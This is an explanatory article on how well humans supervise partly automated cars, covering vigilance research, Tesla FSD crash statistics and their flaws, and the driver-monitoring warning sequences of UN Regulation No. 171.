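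Bainbridge considered it "humanly impossible" to keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, a person also can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

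The evidence for these claims varies. The claim about vigilance rests on Mackworth's experiments, but "impossible" is too strong for a decline of about 10% in half an hour. Bainbridge cites studies for the contrast between experienced and inexperienced operators, but only asserts that unused physical skills deteriorate. That is plausible, but how fast they deteriorate matters a great deal. A driver who uses assistance only on motorways still drives by hand in town, unlike an operator who hardly ever controls the plant manually.

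The logical difficulty arises when a person would struggle to recognise the right decision, as in a chemical process with many interacting variables. It applies less to a car, because most passengers can tell when it is drifting out of its lane, and the driver's problem is usually noticing in time.

Other parts of the argument depend on how the designer divides the work. An operator gets an arbitrary set of leftover tasks only if nobody plans the human's job. Bainbridge accepted this, presented the problems as consequences of the "classic" approach to automation, and devoted much of the paper to possible remedies.

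*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training, procedures and automation seldom work without human variability, and rejects the assumption that this variability is mainly a weakness to be controlled. Bainbridge made the related point that procedures cannot cover every event, so operators have to fill the gaps. A person whose attention varies may still be the only one who can deal with a hazard that no engineer foresaw.

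### Redesigning the job

Better feedback could help with the supervisor's extra step. Bainbridge wanted automation to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. In a car, a display of the vehicles and pedestrians the system has detected would spare the driver some guessing. But the driver would still have to notice when one was missing, and Bainbridge expected people to stop watching displays when failures were very rare.

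Alarms avoid that problem. Warm and colleagues describe several experiments, one using a simulated air traffic control screen, in which reliable cues that a signal was about to appear eliminated the vigilance decrement. But a cue can help a driver only if some part of the car detects what the driving system has missed. If engineers can build such a detector, they might do better to let it apply the brakes. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build a plant if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

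Another approach is to have the person do more of the work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested frequent switching in a separate experiment. People performed three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one automated for ten, and then took it back. Automating one task generally helped with the others, at least until people had practised, and taking it back caused no lasting drop in performance. But people reported only 25% to 50% of the small deviations in the automated task, and ten minutes is far too short to show whether skills fade.

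The machine could also adjust the division of work to the person's condition. In *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Rauffet (2021) combines bodily and behavioural measurements to estimate an operator's workload, so that the system can offer help when the operator is struggling. *Automation and Human Factors*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), advises designers not to automate so much that users become bored, and to give users something to think about without making them multitask.

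Shorter watches have the most direct experimental support. The evidence includes Mackworth's half-hour break and an early experiment, described by Klein and Feltmate, in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Control rooms can rotate staff, but a lone driver has nobody to take over. The driver can rest by stopping the car, whereas switching off the assistance replaces supervision with the work of driving.

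### When better automation makes the pair less safe

An illustrative calculation shows how these human limits can cancel out an improvement in the machine. If a system needs a human to intervene once every 1,000 miles and the human misses 1% of those occasions, one failure goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. If an improved system needs help only once every 10,000 miles, but its more relaxed supervisor misses 20% of those occasions, one failure goes uncaught every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

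In general, let N be the number of miles between needed interventions and m the share of them that the human misses. An unprevented failure then occurs once every N/m miles. Replacing system 1 with system 2 makes the pair less safe when

m₂ / m₁ > N₂ / N₁

The pair becomes less safe only if the human's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the distance between interventions. In the example, the distance grows tenfold, so the miss rate would have to rise above 10%.

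| Miles between needed interventions | Share the human misses | Miles between unprevented failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| 200,000 | 100% | 200,000 |

The last row shows why the problem eventually ends. Nobody can miss more than 100% of the occasions, so once the new system's N reaches N₁/m₁, here 100,000 miles, the new pair is at least as safe as the old one even if the human never looks up. A hundredfold improvement in the machine guarantees this whatever the supervisor does, but a smaller one may not. If the original supervisor had missed 20% of the occasions instead of 1%, a fivefold improvement would have been enough.

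The formula assumes that failures are equally serious with both systems and ignores the harm that a needless intervention can cause. The miss rate must also be the rate for the failures that actually occur. If low sun dazzles both the camera and the driver, for example, a miss rate based on the driver's average alertness would be too low.

None of this proves that improving the automation makes supervision less safe. In the gauge experiment, the automation with constant reliability missed seven faults every ten minutes when its reliability was low and two when it was high, leaving the human to catch them. The human and the automation together would have missed more faults at high reliability only if the human's miss rate had been more than 3.5 times as high, and the researchers found no significant difference in that rate. They suspected that complacency could still limit safety at 99% reliability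 or more, but did not test automation that reliable.

Applying the calculation to cars requires studies, on real roads and test tracks, of how drivers' miss rates change as failures become rarer. The calculation also gives a target for devices that check drivers' attention. In the example with help needed every 10,000 miles, such a device would have to bring the miss rate below 10% to make the pair safer than it was with the less capable system.

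## How well drivers monitor in practice

On a test track, researchers can measure drivers' miss rates directly by staging a failure and counting the drivers who miss it. Every driver faces the same hazard, so researchers can change the instructions or the warnings and see whether more people cope. But the drivers know they are in an experiment, and the test can't show how often the failure would happen on the road.

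Cameras in cars on public roads record how people behave over weeks or months of ordinary use. Serious failures are rare, so researchers mostly have to judge attention from where drivers look and when they take over.

Crash and insurance records cover far more driving, and they include the injuries and deaths that supervision should prevent. However, they reflect the driver and the system together, so a low crash rate may mean that drivers are watching well or that they seldom need to intervene. People who buy a feature or switch it on may also be more careful than other drivers, or use it on easier roads.

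### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to step in to avoid hitting it.

The researchers reminded drivers to supervise and told them explicitly about the system's limits and their own responsibility. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the car or bag.

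The researchers attribute these crashes to drivers wrongly expecting the car to respond. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. A driver who trusts the car to brake may spend the last few seconds waiting for it to do so. A camera that checked only where people look would have classified these drivers as attentive.

The 28% corresponds to the miss rate in the earlier calculation, for one kind of failure after half an hour of reliable automation. Because the study had only 76 people, the true rate for such drivers could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. Some drivers may have decided that a bag was not worth braking for, although that would not explain hitting a car. The rate on the road could be higher or lower, because an owner who has used a system for two years has seen it succeed far more often and perhaps fail a few times.

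A follow-up, *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019), examined the complete drives of 54 of these participants. It found three patterns of behaviour before the obstacle appeared that were associated with a later crash. Some of the drivers who crashed showed these patterns even though everyone had received the same warnings about their role. It may therefore be possible to spot such drivers in time, but an algorithm built on data from 54 people needs testing on others.

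### Owners on public roads

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman et al., 2019), a study from MIT, was much more reassuring. The researchers recorded Tesla owners using Autopilot, the company's older level 2 system. They reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, picked out the "tricky situations" among them, and checked whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time. They concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance".

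A post by Rei in *MIT Study*, on the technology site Slashdot, reports that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of roughly 8,700 tricky situations. They responded promptly in another 4.5%, and the remaining 4.9% were classed as "other". The researchers found no slow responses and no misses.

The sample is large, but every case in it began with Autopilot disengaging. It leaves out any episode in which a driver was reading a phone and the car happened to cope. The result therefore describes how drivers behave when they do take over, and can't be used to estimate how often they weren't watching.

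These owners also had a lot of practice. They drove 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot, and averaged at least one disengagement for every six miles of Autopilot use. Taking over that often soon teaches a driver what the car cannot do. The same people might watch less carefully if the car needed them only once a month. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* criticised the study for relying on machine learning while avoiding the harder human-factors questions, and argued that it fell well short of showing that concerns about Autopilot were unfounded.

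A later study from the same MIT programme, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, measured where drivers looked. It used 290 occasions when the driver chose to take over, according to InsideEVs. Drivers looked away from the road more with Autopilot on, and fewer of their glances were related to driving. Electrek described this as a noticeable drop in attention.

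The two MIT results are compatible, because a driver can look at the screen more often and still take over before a difficult junction that they know is coming. Glances are a better measure of readiness for a surprise, since the driver can't plan when to look up for it. But looking away from the road doesn't necessarily mean missing a hazard, and the glance study did not show that these drivers were more likely to crash.

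Monitoring can also get worse over weeks of use, which a test lasting one afternoon would miss. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, gave 20 people cars to drive for a month. Ten of them had a Volvo that could steer within its lane as well as control its speed. By the end of the month, these drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but research on complacency would predict a change in this direction.

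All of these studies involved systems less capable than those on sale in 2026. Drivers now need to step in less often, so the vigilance Fridman and colleagues observed may not have lasted.

### Crash and insurance records

IIHS (2024) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found little evidence in crash and insurance records that partial automation makes driving much safer. The IIHS president, David Harkey, compared the technology to "power windows or heated seats". The clearest results came from BMW and Nissan vehicles that had been on the road for years. A 2024 IIHS study confirmed a 2021 finding that partial automation gave these vehicles no additional safety benefit.

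Crash records can show a benefit when one exists. Automatic emergency braking combined with a collision warning cut rear-end crashes in half, according to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*, and the warning alone cut them by 27%. Unlike partial automation, which relies on the driver to step in when it fails, emergency braking acts when the driver has failed to brake.

Insurance data could miss a real benefit, because insurers generally know which cars have a feature but not whether it was on. Suppose owners use lane centring for a tenth of their miles and it halves their crashes on those miles. If crashes would otherwise be spread evenly across all miles, the total falls by only 5%, which is hard to detect among other differences between cars. A harmful effect of the same size would be just as hard to detect. The cars were also five to eleven years old, and newer systems may do better.

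### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla makes far larger claims for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, its most capable level 2 system. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page in 2026 listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD on and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, a rate eight times as high. The FSD figure is based on 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

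The main objection is to the comparison group. Tesla counted only its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of them much milder. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the method, and ten called the statistics misleading marketing. The comparison was the basis for a 2025 claim that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot were ten times safer. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, redid the calculation with airbag crashes on both sides and got a ratio of about three.

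Even a ratio of three doesn't isolate the effect of FSD. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8, so many of the other vehicles lack automatic braking and blind-spot warnings. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on in the five seconds before impact, whereas the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver notices a problem late, takes over and crashes six seconds later, Tesla leaves the crash out of the FSD total, even though poor supervision may have caused it.

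Koopman adds in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that a violent crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. Tesla still used the disputed statistics when it sought approval from Dutch and Swedish regulators, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026).

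A fairer comparison is between FSD and similar Teslas driven by hand. Using Tesla's figures from November 2025, Koopman calculates that cars went 1.8 times as far between major collisions with FSD on. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators, makes the same kind of comparison. It reports that in North America in 2025, Teslas using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than hand-driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. Separating the results by road type matters because highways, where crashes are less frequent, made up 63% of FSD miles and 46% of hand-driven miles.

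The dossier acknowledges that Tesla did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving in this comparison, and drivers may consider those things when deciding whether to use FSD. If a driver switches it off when heavy rain starts, the riskier driving in the rain counts towards the figures for hand-driven cars. The comparison is biased in favour of FSD if drivers switch it off when conditions get worse, as the researchers Reuters consulted say they often do.

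Tesla's newest figures come from customers in five European countries between April and August 2026. Reuters reports that Teslas using FSD had three collisions on highways and nine on other roads, while hand-driven Teslas had 137 and 490. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the distances as 102 million km with FSD and 1,296 million km by hand, and repeats Tesla's claim of 4.1 times fewer crashes overall.

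Part of that advantage comes from the mix of roads. If the FSD cars had crashed at the hand-driven rate for each type of road, they would have had about 40 collisions instead of 12, a ratio of 3.4. Because 12 collisions is a small sample, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 6.5, allowing only for chance. Tesla's July figure was 5.2, and it fell as the company collected more data.

| FSD compared with | What counts as a crash | Distance between crashes, as a multiple |
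|---|---|---|
| Average US vehicle, Tesla's 2025 claim (Autopilot included) | Airbag crashes for Tesla, tow-away crashes for the rest | 10 |
| Average US vehicle, reanalysis for Reuters (Autopilot included) | Airbag crashes for both | About 3 |
| Hand-driven Teslas, Koopman's calculation | Major collisions | 1.8 |
| Hand-driven Teslas by road type, North America, Tesla | Major collisions | 1.7 to 3.2 |
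| Hand-driven Teslas, Europe, adjusted for road type | Collisions | 3.4 |

FSD cars do better in every row, and the comparisons with hand-driven Teslas are harder to dismiss than the headline claim. But the counts are Tesla's own, and the adjustments it could not make might shrink or reverse the advantage. Koopman thinks FSD may or may not turn out to be more dangerous than driving by hand.

Judging how well drivers supervise requires knowing how often the system needs their help, even if the crash rate is accurate. Suppose that every major collision with FSD came from a failure the driver missed. A rate of one collision per 5.3 million miles would then mean that drivers missed one failure in 1,000 if the system needed help every 5,300 miles, but one in ten if it needed help every 530,000 miles. Tesla tracks driver interventions internally, according to Reuters, but publishes only its headline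 safety claims.

### Reports of sleeping drivers

Some drivers have stopped supervising altogether. NBC News collected 43 videos that appeared to show Tesla owners sleeping or paying no attention while the car drove, including 17 from 2026. It also found 13 citations issued to California drivers. One owner who sleeps while the system drives told the broadcaster, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away" (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*).

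Two later accounts rely on the same 43 videos, so they add no independent evidence. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, cites the videos in demanding federal action. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) then cites Krishnamoorthi.

Fadilpasic also reports that in November 2026, police in Ottawa stopped a Tesla whose driver had closed eyes and no hands on the wheel. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes other clips of people playing video games and typing on laptops. People who post such clips want an audience, so some may have staged them.

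Even after a serious crash, it can be unclear whether a self-driving system was on. In October 2026 a Tesla hit a patrol car on a California motorway. The 22-year-old driver told the authorities that he had fallen asleep with the car in self-driving mode, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* notes that reports differed on whether FSD was on, which only the car's data could settle.

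These cases prove that drivers can fall asleep without the car stopping them in time, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. A rate requires a complete count of events and the distance over which they occurred, and the videos provide neither. According to Tesla's dossier, owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles using FSD. Dividing that by 43 gives one sleeping driver per 150 million miles, but this figure is meaningless because hardly anyone films themselves falling asleep.

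Crash counts have the same weakness. In NHTSA's first count of crashes involving level 2 systems, published in 2022, 273 of the 392 crashes (70%) were in Teslas, as Senator Blumenthal's office (2022) pointed out. If Teslas also drove 70% of the miles on such systems, their crash rate was average, and if they drove 90%, it was well below average. Manufacturers do not have to give NHTSA those mileages. Senator Markey's office (2026) quotes the agency's caution that it has not adjusted the crash data for "any measure of exposure".

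Incident reports are more useful for finding defects. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after collecting 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic laws with FSD on, including running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road, according to AP's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* (2025). NHTSA is examining, among other things, whether drivers had enough warning or time to respond. If they didn't, more attentive supervision might not have prevented the crashes.

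Tesla reports that its driver monitoring system had issued a warning in the seven seconds before 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America. It also reports 67% fewer "fatigue events" on highways in cars using FSD than in cars driven by hand. But both figures depend on what the car can detect. Some owners defeat the cabin camera with sunglasses or a photograph, and a driver asleep behind dark glasses may not be counted. The fatigue comparison may also be skewed, because Tesla says its detector responds to "fatigued driving patterns", and a drowsy person may produce fewer of those when the car steers itself.

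The car's own messages may add to the problem. Krishnamoorthi's office objects to one that reads "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", because it seems to recommend the system just when the driver has become less able to supervise it. NHTSA has raised a similar concern with Tesla, which tells drivers in its manuals to stay attentive at all times.

### Who is able to supervise

In November 2026, a dispute over older drivers raised the question of whether some people can monitor such a system at all. Tesla had promoted FSD with a video of a 93-year-old woman in San Diego who uses it to run errands and visit her family, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that FSD "enables safer mobility for senior citizens". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, contrasted this with Tesla's statement that no FSD feature can replace an attentive driver.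 In the same article, Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, argued that slow reactions, poor vision or memory problems make someone "a poor backup for the software".

The argument is sound but limited, and lawyers who sue over crashes have an interest in making it. Osmonbekov cites a 2025 University of Iowa study, which found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be responsible for crashes involving right turns and for crashes at traffic signals. The team suggested that worse eyesight, slower reactions and reduced flexibility might explain this. The study looked at people driving by hand, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they would supervise a semi-autonomous system.

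For an older person who will drive anyway, using FSD should be compared with driving without it. FSD might detect a cyclist they would have missed, and they might catch some of its errors. Together they could be safer than the person alone, even if the person is a worse supervisor than a 40-year-old. But for someone who has stopped driving, or ought to, and drives because the car seems able to manage, using FSD should be compared with taking a taxi or getting a lift from a relative.

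Age is only a rough guide in either case. According to Tesla's dossier, the driver of a level 2 car must be able to perform the whole driving task immediately whenever required. So anyone who could not safely drive a road by hand at that moment, in that weather, cannot supervise a car on it. This rules out a drowsy 30-year-old, as well as the people Koopman describes who buy such systems intending to ride home drunk.

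Passing that test is not enough to make someone a good supervisor. The drivers who hit the car or the bag on the test track could presumably have steered round it in ordinary driving. A supervisor also has to know where the system tends to fail, and be willing to brake before it is clear whether the system will fail. A licence examiner tests neither, and a new owner can learn where the system tends to fail only by using it or reading about it.

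## Checking that the human is paying attention

A licence examiner cannot tell which drivers will supervise well, so the car has to do much of the work of detecting inattentive ones. A driver monitoring system uses cameras and sensors in the cabin to estimate whether the driver is attentive, and warns them when they don't seem to be. Whether it can keep drivers' miss rate low enough depends on how closely its measurements track whether drivers notice hazards.

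### What the sensors measure

The cheapest method uses a sensor, already present in most power steering, that measures how hard the driver is twisting the wheel. Even a relaxed hand usually pulls a little to one side, so the software treats a period with no pull as a sign that the driver has let go. A driver whose two hands balance each other may therefore get a needless warning. The method also misses a driver who hangs a hand on the wheel while reading a phone.

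A touch sensor in the steering wheel's rim detects a hand by its effect on an electric field, so the driver doesn't have to pull on it. This prevents many needless warnings, although thick gloves can weaken the signal. Like the steering sensor, it can't detect where the driver is looking.

To track where the driver is looking, the car needs a camera facing them, usually with infrared lamps so that it also works at night. Software finds the pupils and the lamps' reflections on the eyes, and uses them to estimate the direction of the driver's gaze. Some sunglasses, strong sunlight or a raised hand can hide the eyes. The software may then use the direction of the head instead, but this misses a driver who looks down without moving their head.

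Some drivers deliberately defeat these checks. Combining several sensors makes that harder, but they all measure the body, so they can miss a driver who holds the wheel and faces the road while thinking about something else. The introduction to UN Regulation No. 171, the approval rule for level 2 systems, states that driver monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement" (text in the Official Journal of the European Union). Software can look for indirect signs, such as a gaze that has stopped moving around the scene, but a driver on a straight, empty road may have good reason to keep looking ahead.

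### The warning sequence in Regulation No. 171

According to the same introduction, drivers "shall permanently monitor the environment". Since no sensor can verify that, the Regulation limits how long drivers can take their hands off the wheel or look away. It defines disengagement broadly, as a driver's current inability to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene, but the tests for it are physical. A driver with no hands on the wheel is "motorically" disengaged, and a driver looking away from every area that matters to the driving at that moment is visually disengaged. The manufacturer specifies these areas but is not allowed to include the instrument panel, so staring at the speedometer counts as looking away.

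The system may switch on only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can check whether the driver is disengaged. If the car temporarily cannot tell where the driver is looking, it must not steer out of its lane.

The original version of the Regulation, in force since September 2024, sets the following sequence for hands. The times are the latest permitted above 10 km/h, so a manufacturer may warn sooner or skip a stage.

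1. After 5 seconds without hands on the wheel, the car shows a hands-on request. It may wait up to 5 seconds longer if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road.
2. Within 10 seconds of that request, it adds a sound or a vibration.
3. Within another 10 seconds, it starts bringing itself to a stop.

The sequence for eyes is faster:

1. After 5 seconds of looking away, the driver gets an eyes-on request, which normally combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration.
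2. Within 3 seconds, the request becomes more intense and must include a sound or vibration.
3. Within another 5 seconds, a "direct control alert" tells the driver to take over the steering, or the steering and speed, immediately. Looking up is no longer enough, because the alert ends only when the driver is steering without assistance.
4. No later than 10 seconds after the request first intensified, the car starts bringing itself to a stop.

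A car that can change lanes once the driver confirms must also be able to change lanes during an emergency stop on a motorway, moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder where that is possible and safe.

A driver can interrupt the sequence quite easily, because looking back at the road for as little as 200 milliseconds can count as renewed attention. Manufacturers must require a longer look where the situation calls for it. They must also have some way to deal with a driver who keeps glancing away, but under the original version they can choose the method.

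The original lockout was also mild. The manufacturer had to disable the system for the rest of the trip only if the driver's inattention had triggered more than one emergency stop, so a driver could ignore every warning, let the car begin to stop, and switch the assistance back on.

### The distance covered before each alert

At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres every second. The table shows the case where the driver looks away, never looks back, and gets each warning at the last permitted moment. The right-hand column uses the stricter limits that now apply when the car allows hands-off driving.

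| Stage | Hands-on driving | Hands-off driving |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes-on request | 5 s, 167 m | 3.7 s, 124 m |
| Request intensifies | 8 s, 267 m | 6.7 s, 224 m |
| Direct control alert | 13 s, 433 m | 11.7 s, 390 m |
| Car starts to stop | 18 s, 600 m | 16.7 s, 557 m |

If the car slowed at a steady 3 metres per second squared, a moderate rate chosen here for illustration, it would need another 11 seconds and 185 metres to stop. In hands-on driving, it would come to rest almost 800 metres from where the driver stopped watching.

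A driver who lets go of the wheel but keeps watching the road has even longer. The first request may come after 333 metres and the second after 667, and the car may travel a kilometre before it starts to stop. This is less alarming because the driver can see what is ahead.

Suppose instead that a driver looks away when a stationary lorry is 250 metres ahead and the assistance fails to detect it. In hands-on driving, the first warning may come with 83 metres left, but firm braking from this speed takes about 93 metres, so even an instant reaction would be too late. The hands-off limit leaves 126 metres, which is just enough for a driver who brakes firmly within a second.

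The warnings are therefore better at breaking a habit of inattention than at protecting a driver from a particular hazard. For that protection, the Regulation relies partly on automatic emergency braking, which every car with such a system must have.

### Letting go of the wheel

The original Regulation had no provision for dropping the hands-on request, and it left blank the rules for manoeuvres the car starts by itself. The 01 series of amendments, the first set of major changes, filled both gaps. Since 26 September 2025, it has bound every country that applies the Regulation, according to the United Nations (2025).

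The car may now stop asking for hands on the wheel on motorways, at up to 130 km/h. In return, it must react sooner when the driver looks away. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the official Spanish text, gives a limit of 5 seconds at speeds up to 60 km/h and 3.5 seconds at 130 km/h, with a straight line between them. For a speed v between 60 and 130 km/h, the limit in seconds is

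t = 5 − 1.5 × (v − 60) / 70

which gives about 3.7 seconds at 120 km/h.

When the car detects that the driver will soon have to hold the wheel, it must prompt them to do so at least 5 seconds beforehand. It must also issue an eyes-on request if the driver's gaze has not moved for a significant time, which is the closest the rule comes to testing whether the driver's mind is wandering.

The car may also start a manoeuvre such as a lane change by itself, but the 01 series allows this only on a motorway and only while the hands-on requests are active. The driver must have time to reject the manoeuvre. The car must not begin it if the driver has received an eyes-on request in the previous 7 seconds.

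Other changes close loopholes. UNECE requires systems to be designed so that tapping the wheel does not satisfy a hands-on request. If a driver responds to an eyes-on request but looks away again for one second within the next two seconds, the system must immediately issue a new request. A single emergency stop now disables the system for at least 30 minutes. So does a second direct control alert caused by prolonged inattention, or a third intensified request within half an hour.

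The 02 series would go further by letting the car start manoeuvres with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on the wheel on all other roads, including city streets, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a statement by the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads. The series would also strengthen the checks on the driver.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records that countries voted to adopt the 02 series in June 2026. The series is not yet in force because, like Regulation No. 185, it must first complete the six-month objection period, which can't end before the last week of December.

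A smaller change to the 01 series would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes these as roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h, a barrier between the two directions, and no junctions or crossings at the same level as the road. Some of these roads allow cyclists, unlike motorways, so manufacturers would have to show that the system can operate safely around them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, the UN working party on automated vehicles sent this proposal for a vote in November 2026, after Norway had asked what safety benefit it would bring.

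### What the checks achieve

Cameras catch inattention much sooner than steering sensors do. In January 2022 the American motoring club AAA published tests in which drivers took their hands off the wheel and looked down. Cars with driver-facing cameras warned them about 50 seconds earlier, on average, than cars that relied on steering input, a difference of well over a kilometre at motorway speed.

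Drivers respond to warnings, but not always by paying more attention. For a study published in 2024, IIHS had 14 people drive a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car's sensor measured pressure on the wheel, and the drivers learned from the warnings to put a hand there promptly. As a result, reminders escalated less than half as often after the first week, but some drivers returned to what they had been doing after touching the wheel.

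A gaze camera should work better, since looking at the road is closer to what supervision requires. But it would not have helped the test-track drivers who crashed while looking at the obstacle.

IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in partly automated cars in March 2024. It wanted cars to check both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate warnings quickly, and lock out drivers who ignored them. Of 14 systems, it rated 11 poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. The ratings showed that most manufacturers had left out protections that at least one competitor already offered. However, they assess only design, and nobody has shown that cars with better ratings crash less.

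### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla's recall of just over two million vehicles in the United States began the largest test of whether a regulator can improve such checks after cars have been sold. NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for a system that let them do so little. Tesla responded with a software update that added more prominent warnings, more checks when drivers switched on the steering feature, and a suspension for those who repeatedly failed to respond.

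NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes when it closed its investigation in April 2024. It could establish how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. An attentive driver would have had at least 5 seconds to see the hazard in 59 of these, and at least 10 seconds in 19. These figures suggest many of the drivers were not watching, although some may have watched and waited for the car to act.

If a driver looked away just as the hazard came into view, a warning 5 seconds later would have given them at least 5 more seconds to react in the 19 crashes where the hazard was visible longest. In some of the other crashes, the warning would have come at the moment of impact.

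At the same time, NHTSA opened a second inquiry to determine whether the recall had worked. It had learned of 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. It also objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Without knowing how many miles the updated cars had driven, we can't tell from 20 crashes whether the update reduced the crash rate. But the safeguard is unlikely to help inattentive drivers, who need it most, if they can switch it off.

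### Tests and standards beyond the legal minimum

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety star ratings, gave driver monitoring more weight in its 2026 criteria. Cars earn more credit for tracking the driver's eyes and head in real time, and for making emergency systems more sensitive when the driver is distracted or impaired. They also earn credit for detecting that the driver has stopped responding and coming to a controlled stop.

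Euro NCAP's criteria treat repeated glances more precisely than the original Regulation No. 171 does. A car should detect both a single look away of 3 to 4 seconds and short glances away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30. This would catch a driver who types a message and looks up after every word, which a simple 5-second timer would miss. However, the star ratings are voluntary, and a manufacturer can sell a car that scores badly.

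In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 5283-1, a technical specification on driver readiness in partly automated cars. It gives engineers a common reference for judging when a driver is unready and how the car should intervene. It has no legal force unless a regulator adopts it or a contract includes it.

### Assistance that feels like automation

ETSC objects that the newer rules create a "grey zone" between assistance and automation, in which the car does more of the driving but the human remains fully responsible and must intervene in a split second when it fails. It also argues that watching the road is a poor safeguard if the driver's mind is elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reports that Norway welcomed the improved driver monitoring in the 02 series, but told the UN working party that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started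 by the car might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

The Regulation keeps the roles of driver and system distinct in law. It states that responsibility never passes from the driver to the system, and it requires the system's display to be clearly different from that of any automated driving system in the same car. But ETSC and Norway are worried about how drivers behave, and the Regulation's introduction supports their concern. It warns that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less, "even to the point of confusing the system with fully automated driving".

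Carmakers emphasise comfort and a lower workload. They can also argue that a camera makes hands on the wheel less important, because a driver who is watching the road with free hands is better placed to react than one who is holding the wheel and looking at a phone. AAA's results partly support that argument. Tesla also points to its crash figures, which have the weaknesses already described. None of this evidence isolates the effect of either disputed change: letting drivers take their hands off the wheel, or letting the car start an overtaking manoeuvre.

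China asked the working party whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies in the one before. That explains why the rules keep changing but doesn't answer China's question. The working party adopted the draft 02 series in January 2026, less than four months after the 01 series became binding, so there had been little time to learn from cars approved under it.

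ETSC wants a European agency to investigate crashes involving such systems. It describes Europe as "driving blind" compared with the United States, where manufacturers must report these crashes to NHTSA. That description is a little unfair, because Regulation No. 171 requires manufacturers to report serious crashes to the authorities that approved the car. But those reports are scattered among national authorities, which makes them a poor substitute for one public record.

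### Cameras in every new car

Since 7 July 2026, every new car, van, lorry and bus sold in the European Union, with or without automation, has needed a system that warns distracted drivers. New models have needed one since July 2024. The system must warn drivers who look down, for example at a phone in their lap, for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or for more than 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h.

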